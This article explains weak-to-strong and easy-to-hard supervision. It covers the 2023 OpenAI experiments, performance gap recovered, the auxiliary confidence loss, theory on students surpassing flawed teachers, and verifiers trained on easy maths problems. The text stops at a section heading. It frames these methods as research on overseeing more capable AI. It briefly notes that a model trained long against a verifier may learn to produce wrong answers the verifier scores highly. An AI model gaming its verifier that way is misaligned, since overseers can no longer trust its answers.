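# Weak-to-strong and easy-to-hard supervision as ways of making AI models more capable

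## What are weak-to-strong and easy-to-hard supervision, and why were they proposed?

Weak-to-strong supervision and easy-to-hard supervision are two ways of training an AI model when correct answers to the training problems are scarce or missing. In weak-to-strong supervision, a less capable model or person (the weak teacher) supplies the training signal for a more capable model (the strong student). In easy-to-hard supervision, a model trains on reliable answers to easy problems, and its trainers hope it will also do well on hard problems for which they have no answers. Safety researchers took up both methods to study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Developers have also used them to get better scores or cheaper training.

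### The problem of grading work beyond one's ability

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples chosen for some task. Each example usually has a label, which is the answer the model is trained to give, and researchers call correct labels ground truth. A verifier is a model or program that scores a proposed answer. In reinforcement learning, a model's attempts are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A learned verifier that supplies these scores is called a reward model. When the scores come from an automatic check, such as running a program's tests, the procedure is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Distillation trains one model to imitate the outputs or probabilities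 of another, usually larger, model.

Most of these methods depend on a person who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Ansh points out in *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that supervised learning in particular relies heavily on labellers who are more capable than the model that learns from them. So does reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turned pretrained models into chat assistants. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant then trains against the reward model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) ask what happens when a model writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. The people grading it could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run, so training would reward whatever looks right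 to them.

This is the problem of scalable oversight. One response is to strengthen the overseer, for instance by giving human graders an AI assistant that criticises the answers they are grading. Weak-to-strong supervision leaves the overseer weak and tries to get the student to generalise correctly from flawed labels. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* gives an example. Suppose we want a large model to tell us the truth about questions we cannot answer. We train it on questions that people can answer, though with some mistakes, and hope that it learns the concept of truth and not the labellers' habits.

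### The 2023 OpenAI experiments

In 2023 nobody had a broadly superhuman model on which to try this. Burns and colleagues, who worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, therefore put a small model in the human's place and a large one in the place of the future system. Their models were pretrained-only relatives of GPT-4, and the largest had used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. For each task they did the following:

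1. They fine-tuned a small model on ground truth. This is the weak teacher.
2. They had the weak teacher label a fresh set of examples, and fine-tuned a large model on those labels, mistakes included. This is the strong student.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on ground truth. Its score is the ceiling: what the large model can do with proper supervision.

The student's score normally lands somewhere between the teacher's and the ceiling. Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far up it lands:

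PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right, the large model trained on ground truth gets 80%, and the student gets 72%. Then PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as the model trained on ground truth.

The formula leaves out how well the large model would have done without fine-tuning. If the large model in the example already scored 75% from a plain prompt, fine-tuning would have made it worse, but the student's PGR would still be 0.6. In practice, some strong students with much weaker teachers did worse on chess puzzles than the same model without fine-tuning. On seven of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well from a prompt with five correctly solved examples as they did after fine-tuning on ground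 truth.

Results varied widely by task. The language tasks were 22 public datasets on topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all recast as yes-or-no questions. On these, plain fine-tuning on weak labels recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers and very large students, and often more than 50% for the largest students. The share of the gap recovered (PGR) also rose with student size, which is encouraging for supervising much larger students than those tested.

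In chess the model had to find the best first move in a puzzle. With the smallest teachers PGR was close to zero. It could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but for a given teacher it fell as the student grew, the reverse of what happened on the language tasks. (Going through a chain of intermediate models helped here.)

The third task was reward modelling, on the data OpenAI used for ChatGPT. Each item paired two answers to the same prompt, and a human had marked the better one. Plain fine-tuning recovered roughly 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Training first on the text of the answers, without the human preferences, added about 10 to 20 percentage points. The method did worst on the task closest to its intended use, since reward modelling is the only one of the three tasks that is a step in RLHF.

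### The auxiliary confidence loss

Burns and colleagues' best-known improvement changes what the student trains towards. In plain fine-tuning the target for each question is the teacher's probability that the answer is "yes". The auxiliary confidence loss mixes in the student's own current opinion, rounded to a definite yes (1) or no (0):

target = (1 − α) × teacher's probability + α × student's own rounded answer

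The training loss is then the ordinary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student's prediction moves away from the target. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student clearly favours "yes", then with α at 0.75 the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83. This target pushes the student further towards its own answer, whereas plain fine-tuning would pull it down to the teacher's 0.3.

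With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, describes the same result by saying that GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level teacher typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

The trick works in fewer cases than that headline suggests. It did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students. It also needs a rule for rounding, and Burns and colleagues set the cut-off so that half of each batch counted as "yes", which relies on outside knowledge of how the right answers are distributed. That works for a balanced yes-or-no dataset but not for tasks like writing an essay or a proof, which are what most people want large models for.

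### What the experiments leave open

Burns and colleagues offered their methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them. None of the methods worked in every setting. They also named two ways their experiment is probably easier than the real problem.

One concerns imitation, since a student can fail by learning to predict what its teacher would say, including the errors. GPT-4 has had little practice at predicting a small language model's mistakes, but any future model trained on human writing will have had a great deal of practice at predicting human mistakes. To test how much this might matter, the team wrote the teacher's label into each question, which made copying it trivial. Compared with the original tasks, average PGR fell from roughly 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from roughly 0.8 to about 0.05 with the confidence loss. The test was deliberately extreme,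 but it shows that the good results depend on copying being hard.

The other is leakage from pretraining. The large models had probably read human discussions of questions much like the test questions, so the right answers were easy to elicit. Pretraining text would not contain superhuman knowledge in the same way. A small experiment with image classifiers partly addresses this worry, because the student was built on a vision model that had learned only from unlabelled pictures. AlexNet, an old classifier with 56.6% accuracy, supplied the labels, and the student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of about 0.42. So the effect does not require that the student has seen labelled answers before, though classifying photographs is very different from judging a million lines of code.

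These results all date from 2023 and come from models that have long since been overtaken, and the PGR figures have changed since then. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran a version of the test in which two small open models from the Qwen family judged which of two chat answers is better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days and reached 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code.

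I would be slow to read 0.97 as a solution.

The agents could submit unlimited attempts to a server that held the correct answers and returned a PGR score, but a person supervising a superhuman model would have no such server. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved performance by half a point, which is within the noise.

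### Easy-to-hard supervision

A weak teacher's labels may be wrong on any problem, whereas human experts are usually reliable on some problems and of little help on others. Easy-to-hard supervision assumes the experts' situation, so every label is correct, but only the easier problems have labels.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested how much worse models do on hard problems when they are trained on easy problems instead of hard ones. They measured difficulty in seven ways. Six reflect human notions of difficulty: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, question length, answer length, and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is based on how badly smaller models do on the problem. These measures agreed with one another rather poorly, but models did worse on harder problems by every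 measure.

The experiment compares three versions of a model, all on hard test questions: one trained on easy problems, one trained on hard problems, and one with no training. The score is the supervision gap recovered:

SGR = (easy-trained score − untrained score) / (hard-trained score − untrained score)

SGR resembles PGR, but its floor is the untrained strong model's performance rather than a weak teacher's, which removes the blind spot described above. Across school science, college science and mathematics, trivia and arithmetic word problems, SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. The main model was Llama-2-70b, Meta's open model, and "training" could consist of only putting ten solved examples in the prompt. On college-level science questions, SGR was 74% with 8th-grade science examples and 57% with 3rd-grade ones.

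Labeling easy data can even be a better use of money than labeling hard data. If hard problems cost twice as much to label, spending a fixed budget on easy problems more often than not gave Hase and colleagues better scores on hard test questions. The same was true on their science questions when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

Other experiments give the idea less support. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles and found that they did no better on the hardest puzzles than before fine-tuning. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, challenge the result of Hase and colleagues. They ranked the questions in six benchmarks by how well thousands of language models had answered them, divided each benchmark into ten bands of difficulty, and fine-tuned models on one band at a time. Gains were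 largest in neighbouring bands and shrank with distance, and over large gaps a model could do worse than before fine-tuning. Most human measures of difficulty were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for models, so an "easy" set chosen by school grade may contain many problems that are hard for a model.

I suspect that both groups are right about what they measured.

Hase and colleagues mostly used base models and at most a few hundred examples, enough to bring out knowledge the model already had. Kordi and colleagues trained instruction-trained models for five more rounds on a single difficulty band. Those models had less knowledge left to bring out, and more that further training could disrupt. The training method also seems to matter. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies given answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures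 Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on small graph problems improved results on larger ones under every method tested except plain supervised fine-tuning, and that a form of reinforcement learning did best. Easy-to-hard supervision therefore works over moderate gaps in difficulty, and how large a gap it can cover depends on the model and the training method.

### Safety purpose and capability use

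Most explanations of these results appeal to elicitation, which means bringing out an ability the model already has rather than giving it a new one. Burns and colleagues wanted to use elicitation for safety. If a model can write complicated code, it presumably has some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked, and a weak supervisor might be able to elicit that judgment. But the procedure isn't limited to such judgments. Training on weak labels with the same loss will also bring out skill at chess or physics, and PGR is computed from ordinary test accuracy in either case.

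The researchers who proposed these methods knew they could make models more capable. Burns and colleagues counted it as an advantage that their setup could be useful in practice before superhuman models arrive, and argued that findings which never helped with today's models would be a sign of being on the wrong track. Hase and colleagues hoped for models that do better in medicine, law and engineering with less expert labour, but also noted dual-use concerns. A 2025 forum post, also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, introduces the method as an approach to "alignment (and capabilities)" and calls it "reverse distillation". The post acknowledges that some people might see the method as only capabilities work, but argues that it bears on alignment because accurate labels for human values are hard to get.

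The name covers both an experiment and a training method, which causes some of the confusion. *Is weak to strong generalization an alignment technique* raises the possibility that the setup is best understood as a model of the oversight problem, used to try out solutions. The three steps above support this reading, because the third, training on ground truth, exists only to measure the result. A developer who had ground truth for the whole task and wanted the best possible model would train on it instead of using a weak teacher. Weak teachers and easy problems become attractive for improving performance when correct labels are expensive or nobody has them.

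A capability use is any use of a supervision method to raise task performance or cut the cost of training. It is judged by what the method does in a given training run, regardless of why the method was invented. Training a large model on a small model's mathematics solutions so that it scores higher in mathematics is a capability use. Training a model on imperfect human labels so that it reports security holes in code too complicated for its reviewers has a safety purpose. Burns and colleagues suggested, as a near-term milestone, getting GPT-4 to follow instructions with only GPT-3-level supervision, which would make alignment "much simpler and cheaper today". This would serve both purposes, because safety researchers want models to follow instructions and the method would make that cheaper to achieve.

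## How can a model end up better than the labels it learned from?

On the language tasks of Burns and colleagues, students usually scored higher than the teachers whose labels they learned from. Plain fine-tuning pushes a student to copy its teacher's mistakes, because the training loss is lowest when the student reproduces every label. A large model has more than enough capacity to memorise all the labels, and if it did, it would score the same as its teacher.

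There are two main explanations. The teacher's errors may cancel out, because different labels are wrong in different ways. Or the student's pretraining may have made the true rule easier to learn than the errors. Both explanations fail when the errors follow a pattern that the student can learn.

### Averaging out the errors

Suppose three people label the same yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

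0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The majority is right 78.4% of the time, although nobody in the group does better than 70%. With eleven such labellers, the majority is right about 92% of the time.

Now suppose the three labellers learned from the same faulty textbook and always make the same mistakes. The majority is then right 70% of the time, no more often than a single labeller, and using a thousand labellers with that textbook would not help. If the labellers take their answers from the textbook on half the questions and err independently on the rest, the majority is right 74.2% of the time.

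Label errors can be random or systematic. A random error is unrelated to the content of the question, so a second labeller would probably have avoided it. A systematic error depends on the question, so similar questions repeatedly get the same wrong label. Two label sets with the same number of errors can therefore have very different effects on a model trained on them. Burns and colleagues compared label sets with the same error rate and found that student models did not learn the random errors but did overfit to a weak model's errors later in training.

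A language model trained on many people's answers can learn to give the majority answer, even though nobody counts votes during training. It learns how probable each answer is, so if 70% of the labels for some kind of question are "yes", it gives "yes" a probability of about 0.7. How often it then answers "yes" depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most probable answer. At temperature 1 it answers "yes" 70% of the time, so it is no better than the people it learned from. Near temperature 0 it answers "yes" every time, as a majority vote would.

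Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved this for an idealised model with unlimited data. At temperature 1 the model's expected score is the average of the experts' scores, and an average cannot exceed the best of them. At a low enough temperature the model beats the best expert if, and only if, always choosing its most probable answer does. (Their proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer any given question.)

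They tested the idea on chess by training transformers with 50 million parameters on human games from the website Lichess. The models saw only the moves and the results. One model trained on games between players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300, and a third on players up to 1500. Each model then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish to get its own rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players up to 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500. The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass its players.

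The improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the averaging account. Weak players mostly play sensible moves but occasionally blunder. If they blunder in different ways, the most common move in a critical position is often a good one.

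Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in the data. In positions that came up often, stronger players' moves were less varied, so there were fewer idiosyncratic errors to cancel out. They argue that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. This explanation is plausible, but three models are not much evidence for it. None of the three got far beyond 1500, and a limit on what such a small model can learn from lists of moves would produce the same pattern.

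*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) supports the role of independent errors with a more controlled experiment. It simulated experts who each held correct beliefs about only 20% of the facts in a fictional world, and whose false beliefs were independent. A small language model trained on the writings of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The questions had many possible answers, so the experts' wrong answers were spread across many options while their right answers agreed. Experts who were right only 20% of the time would be useless in a yes-or-no vote.

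Abreu and colleagues also describe two ways a model can outperform every expert it learned from without relying on the experts' errors to cancel out. If experts write mostly about what they know, the model's training text on law comes mainly from lawyers and its text on cryptography mainly from cryptographers, so it becomes good at both. The model may also combine a fact known to one expert with a fact known to another to answer a question that neither could.

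### How independent are the errors of real models?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they tend to choose the same wrong answer. This agreement was stronger between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. So replacing weak teachers with better ones can make voting among the teachers less useful.

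Forecasting gives a sense of the size of the problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. If m forecasters have errors of equal average size, with a correlation of ρ between any two, then averaging their forecasts leaves this share of the squared error:

ρ + (1 − ρ)/m

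Averaging three forecasters with independent errors would remove 67% of the squared error. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, averaging removes 53%. If the correlation is 0.77, it removes 15%, and adding more forecasters could never raise that above 23%.

Experiments with larger groups of models support the same conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on exam-style questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select it. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked models for rough numerical estimates. Averaging across models reduced their bias by a factor of 1.00 (no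 reduction) to 1.65, whereas independent errors would have given a factor of about 3 to 4.

Averaging across labellers also cannot explain the OpenAI results, because in those experiments a single teacher gave each question a single label. A student can still average over similar questions, provided the teacher gets most of them right, but which questions count as similar depends on the student.

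### Why the true rule can be easier to learn

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its internal representation. A good representation places inputs with similar meanings close together. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, illustrate why this matters with a crude teacher that labels film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label.

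A student that only counts words can copy this teacher perfectly by giving weight to those two words and ignoring the rest. A student built on a pretrained representation of meaning would have trouble doing the same. Suppose a glowing review of a war film mentions "horrible" events and gets a negative label. The student represents that review much like other glowing reviews, most of which have the right label, so it can hardly fit the one mistake without also getting those similar reviews wrong.

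Lang and colleagues turn this intuition into a theorem with two main conditions. One concerns the student, which must be robust: it must give the same answer to an input and to its neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same review. The other concerns the data and is called expansion. Take any sizeable group of correctly labelled inputs, say a share s of them all. Its neighbours must include more than c × s of the wrongly labelled inputs. With c at 0.9, half of the correctly labelled reviews must have neighbours among more than 45% of the wrongly labelled ones. (The condition only has to hold for groups that some possible student would answer correctly.)

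The theorem applies separately to each class, such as the truly positive reviews, and assumes that the teacher is wrong on fewer than half of them. It also requires that the student fits the weak labels reasonably well. Then:

student's error ≤ d + α(1 − 1.5c) + r × 2α/(1 − 2α)

Here α is the teacher's error rate, d is how often the student disagrees with the teacher, and r is the share of inputs on which the student is not robust. Suppose the teacher is wrong 20% of the time, the student disagrees with it 20% of the time, c is 0.9, and the student is robust on every input (r = 0). The bound is then 0.2 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.35) = 0.13, so the student is wrong at most 13% of the time. If the student copied the teacher perfectly, d would be 0 and the bound would be −0.07, which is impossible for an error rate. So on any dataset that meets these conditions, a robust student cannot copy its teacher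 perfectly.

To check whether real data meet these conditions, Lang and colleagues tried the two-word teacher on film reviews, with a simple classifier on top of a pretrained sentence model as the student. On negative reviews, the estimated c was 0.85, and the error rate fell from 11% for the teacher to 4% for the student. On positive reviews, c was only 0.50, and the error rate rose from 33% to 35%. So the student corrected its teacher only on the negative reviews, as one would expect from the measured expansion. It also correctly classified 71% to 84% of the reviews that the teacher had left unlabeled, an effect that a companion theorem covers. This is one small experiment, and the method for estimating c is a heuristic.

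### Disagreement with the teacher

If students improve by failing to fit their teacher's errors, then the amount they fail to fit should tell us how much they improve. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a result of this kind for tasks where the answer is a number. Write E(a, b) for the average squared difference between a's answers and b's. Then:

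E(student, truth) ≤ E(teacher, truth) − E(student, teacher)

The last term, the misfit, is how much the student still disagrees with the labels after training. If the teacher's squared error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the student's is at most 6.

The proof is geometric. Think of every function the student could learn as a point on a floor. The truth is one of these points, and the teacher is a point somewhere above the floor. Training moves the student to the point on the floor nearest the teacher, which is directly underneath it. The truth, the student and the teacher then form a right-angled triangle. By Pythagoras, the teacher's squared distance from the truth equals the student's squared distance from the truth plus the square of the teacher's height above the floor, so the student is closer to the truth than the teacher is.

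The theorem makes three assumptions. The student's possible functions must form a convex set, meaning that a blend of any two of them is also available. This holds if training adjusts only the last layer of a network, but not in general if it adjusts the whole network. The student must also be able to represent the true function, and it must find the best fit to the teacher's labels over all possible inputs. Charikar and colleagues relax the last two assumptions, which adds some error terms to the result. In their experiments on predicting the properties of molecules, the gain closely matched the misfit.

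In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extend the result to classification with the cross-entropy loss, which is much closer to how people train language models. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) drop the convexity assumption. They find that a gain is more likely when the student comes close to an average over the many teachers that the same training procedure might have produced, so averaging can matter even when there is only one teacher.

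Disagreement is not good in itself. When Charikar and colleagues had the better model teach the worse one, the misfit between them measured how much accuracy the student had lost.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show how serious this ambiguity is. For students whose training works like the projection onto the floor, they split the teacher's error into a part that the student can represent, and therefore copies, and a part that it cannot, and therefore filters out. The gain is then exact:

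gain = filtered part of the teacher's error − error the student would make even with perfect labels

In one example, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. In another, two situations have the same inputs, teacher labels and trained students, and differ only in the truth, which nobody has observed. Training on the first teacher's labels lowers the squared error by 3 in one situation and raises it by 1 in the other. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two situations. Misfit therefore predicts the gain only if there is independent reason to think the student can represent the truth.

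There is some evidence that large language models already contain the right representation. Burns and colleagues trained simple classifiers on their models' final internal representations, using correct labels, and these scored 72% on average. Models fully fine-tuned on correct labels scored 82%. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained the simple classifier on correct ones, it scored 78%, so training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to extract from the model's representations.

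### Errors the student keeps

Suppose a teacher cannot detect sarcasm and labels all sarcastic praise as positive. A stronger student can recognise sarcasm, so it can learn that sarcastic praise counts as positive. Its better representation makes the teacher's mistake easier to copy.

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the general rule for models that learn a linear function on top of fixed representations. Let y be the list of n correct labels. Let P_w pick out the part of any such list that the weak teacher can express with its main features, and let P_s do the same for the strong student. The average squared gap between the student's predictions and those of the same model trained on correct labels is then approximately:

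‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² / n

The term (I − P_w)y is what the teacher misses because it lacks the features. Applying P_s keeps the part that the student could have learned. So the student falls short in exactly the directions that it can represent and its teacher cannot.

In a small example, the student inherits one kind of error from its teacher but not another. The correct label y is a random number with variance 1. The student's representation contains y itself, but the teacher's contains only a mixture of y and noise. With the mixture that Xue and colleagues use, the teacher's best prediction is 0.6y plus some noise, and its squared error is 0.4. Of this, 0.24 comes from the noise and 0.16 from shrinkage, because the best prediction from a noisy input is scaled towards zero. The student fits these labels almost perfectly in training, including the noise. The noise has no effect on new inputs,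 because the student memorised it using features that carry no information about new cases. The shrinkage remains, because the student can learn "0.6 times y" as a general rule. The student's error is therefore 0.16, compared with the teacher's 0.4, but the same model would have made almost no error if trained on correct labels.

Newer theory largely agrees on this division. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that a student filters out the random variation in its teacher, but that the teacher's structural deficiencies limit how well the student can perform. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) adds that if the teacher has no access to some factor, its labels won't reflect that factor, so the student can't learn it by imitation. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) gives a more optimistic result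 for simplified networks, in which a student can always improve on a teacher whose error is mostly random and can, under some conditions, reduce systematic error as well.

In the example above, the student's error is the square of the teacher's (0.4² = 0.16). *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) proves that the same relation can hold, up to constants, in a simple kind of neural network. This matches the largest gain that earlier work had shown to be possible there. The paper also identifies settings in which the student does not improve on the teacher.

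### Too much training on weak labels

Memorising the teacher's noise did no harm in the example from Xue and colleagues, but it can do harm in other settings. Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, analyse a classifier trained on labels barely better than guesses, and find that it either succeeds or guesses at random. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyse simple image-style networks and find that, when data are plentiful, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but further training can undo the benefit.

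Adding more weak labels can also hurt. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained language models of up to 12.6 billion parameters to imitate other models, some of which were smaller than their students. Larger students beat their teachers only when imitation data was limited. With more data, the student's loss rose back towards the teacher's.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) offers an explanation for how a student can outperform its teacher even when both have the same capacity and training rule and training runs to the end. This happens only for certain numbers of weak labels. With too few, the student learns too little, and with too many, it has enough information to reproduce the teacher's noise. If the student is larger than the teacher, extra labels hurt when weak labels are scarcer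 than the student's own features, and help when the features are scarcer. The models are linear, so the exact thresholds will not carry over to a language model, but the overall pattern matches what Busbridge and colleagues saw.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, got close to the results of ground-truth training by removing wrong labels. But teachers tend to be wrong on hard questions, so filtering out their errors tends to remove hard questions too. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) found that strong students overfit to wrong labels on mathematics problems. It also found that simply filtering those labels out can lower the quality of the remaining questions and leave the student weak on hard ones.

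### When to expect a student to surpass its teacher

The theory and experiments suggest five conditions, each of which a developer can test on a sample of questions with correct answers:

- The student can learn the true rule. If a copy of it trained on a few correct labels, or merely prompted with them, already beats the teacher, this condition probably holds.
- The teacher is right more often than wrong within each kind of question. A good overall average can hide a class, such as sarcastic reviews, where it is nearly always wrong.
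- The teacher's errors look patternless to the student. One test is to paraphrase the questions the teacher got wrong and see whether it gets the paraphrases right. Another is to train a classifier on the student's representation to predict where the teacher errs. If the classifier succeeds, the student can learn those errors too.
- If there are several teachers, they make different mistakes. What matters is how often two teachers that are both wrong give the same wrong answer.
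- Training stops in time. Accuracy on the correctly labelled sample should still be rising, both over the course of training and as the number of weak labels grows.

The sample does not need to be large. Li and Cai show that, in their setting, the number of correct labels needed to choose among teachers depends on how many teachers there are and how hard they are to tell apart, not on the size of the student's representation. But some correct labels are still needed, and there are none for problems that nobody can grade. A developer would have to run these tests on easier problems and hope that the teacher makes the same kind of errors on the hard ones.

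## Can a checker trained on easy problems improve answers to hard ones?

When people can grade only the easy problems in a subject, they can train a verifier on those grades and use it to score attempts at the hard problems. Such verifiers are useful for choosing among many attempts. Training a model to maximize their scores has improved its ability to solve hard problems much less, and if the training goes on long enough, the model may learn to produce wrong answers that the verifier scores highly.

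### Verifiers trained on easy competition problems

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty. The models could train on solutions to the easy problems (levels 1 to 3) but got only the questions for the hard ones (levels 4 and 5). Both the problem-solving models and the verifiers were fine-tuned versions of Llemma, an open mathematics model with 7 or 34 billion parameters (7B or 34B). The final test had 500 problems from all five levels.

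Leaving the hard solutions out of fine-tuning cost little. The 34B model scored 32.2%, against 35.4% after fine-tuning on all levels. Sun and colleagues expected a verifier to carry over even better, because checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. They trained three kinds:

- An outcome reward model learns from whether each solution reached the right final answer. It estimates the probability that a whole solution is correct.
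- A process reward model learns from a right-or-wrong label on every step. It estimates the probability that each step is correct.
- A combined model learns from both kinds of label.

A process reward model needs a rule for combining its step scores into one score for the whole solution. One option is to multiply them, so that a single bad step gives the solution a low score. For example, step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give about 0.16.

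A verifier learns different things from step labels and outcome labels. In a test of 7B verifiers, the process model, trained on step labels, judged 80.4% of steps correctly but only 63.5% of whole solutions. The outcome model, trained on outcome labels, was right on 64.3% of steps and 71.7% of solutions. The combined model, trained on both, was right on 79.8% of steps and 74.4% of solutions. It was also the best at choosing among answers when humans had labelled the steps. When the step labels were generated automatically, adding outcome labels made no significant difference.

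A verifier may carry over to harder problems because many individual steps in a hard solution look much like those in an easy one, even though the hard solution is often longer. Even the outcome models seem to have learned to check steps, since their outputs agreed more closely with the process model's than with the correctness of the final answers.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) also gives a theoretical reason to expect models to be better at checking answers than at producing them. It proves that a reward model whose scores come from a language model's own probabilities can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones while the underlying language model becomes at most a constant factor more likely to produce the right ones. Its test case was finding a route that visits every point exactly once, which can be very hard even though a proposed route is easy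 to check.

### Choosing among many answers

The simplest use of a verifier is reranking, which leaves the model that writes the solutions unchanged. Suppose a model makes six attempts at a problem, and the verifier scores them as follows:

| Final answer | Verifier's scores | Votes | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 15 | 0.7, 0.8 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

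Majority voting picks the most common answer, 12, without using the verifier's scores. Best-of-n picks the answer from the highest-scoring attempt, 40. Weighted voting adds up the scores for each answer and picks the one with the highest total, 15. It can reject the most common answer when that answer is wrong, and a single overrated attempt is less likely to decide the result than in best-of-n.

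One of the real test problems shows the same effect. A robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre and 90 seconds to travel along a hallway, and the question is how long the hallway is. The most popular answer was 36 metres, with 139 votes, from solutions that mixed up hours and seconds. The correct answer, 10 metres, had only 99 votes. The combined verifier gave the 36-metre solutions a total score of 11.3 and the 10-metre solutions 23.7, so weighted voting chose the correct answer.

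With 1,024 attempts per problem, reranking brought the 34B model to 52.5%. Majority voting over 256 attempts by a 34B model also restricted to easy solutions reached at most 46.0%. Some of the difference may come from the extra attempts, but when Sun and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of attempts, weighted voting consistently beat majority voting, with a larger advantage on the hard problems. Even a 7B verifier improved the 34B model's results, so it acted as a kind of weak teacher, although it only graded answers.

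The coding results are similar. On APPS, a set of programming problems, the team trained outcome reward models on introductory problems and tested them on interview and competition problems as well. A 34B model solved 19 of 400 harder problems with a single attempt, and 35 when the reward model chose among 16 attempts. At least one of the 16 attempts was correct on 63 problems, so the reward model chose a correct solution for a little over half of the problems that had one.

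Using a verifier before solutions are finished is riskier. In verifier-guided search, the verifier scores partial solutions, and the model continues only those with the highest scores. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) trained verifiers on MATH levels 1 to 4 and tested them on level 5. They measured how often at least one finished solution was correct. With a single solution, search beat plain sampling by 1 to 5 percentage points. With 32 solutions, it was 33 to 39 points worse, because the verifiers had rejected all the partial solutions that would have led to a correct answer.

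The jump in difficulty explains only part of this failure. Verifiers trained on data that included level 5 problems were still 24 to 38 points behind plain sampling on that level. The test does not contradict the reranking results, because reranking never discards an unfinished solution.

### Verifiers that write out their reasoning

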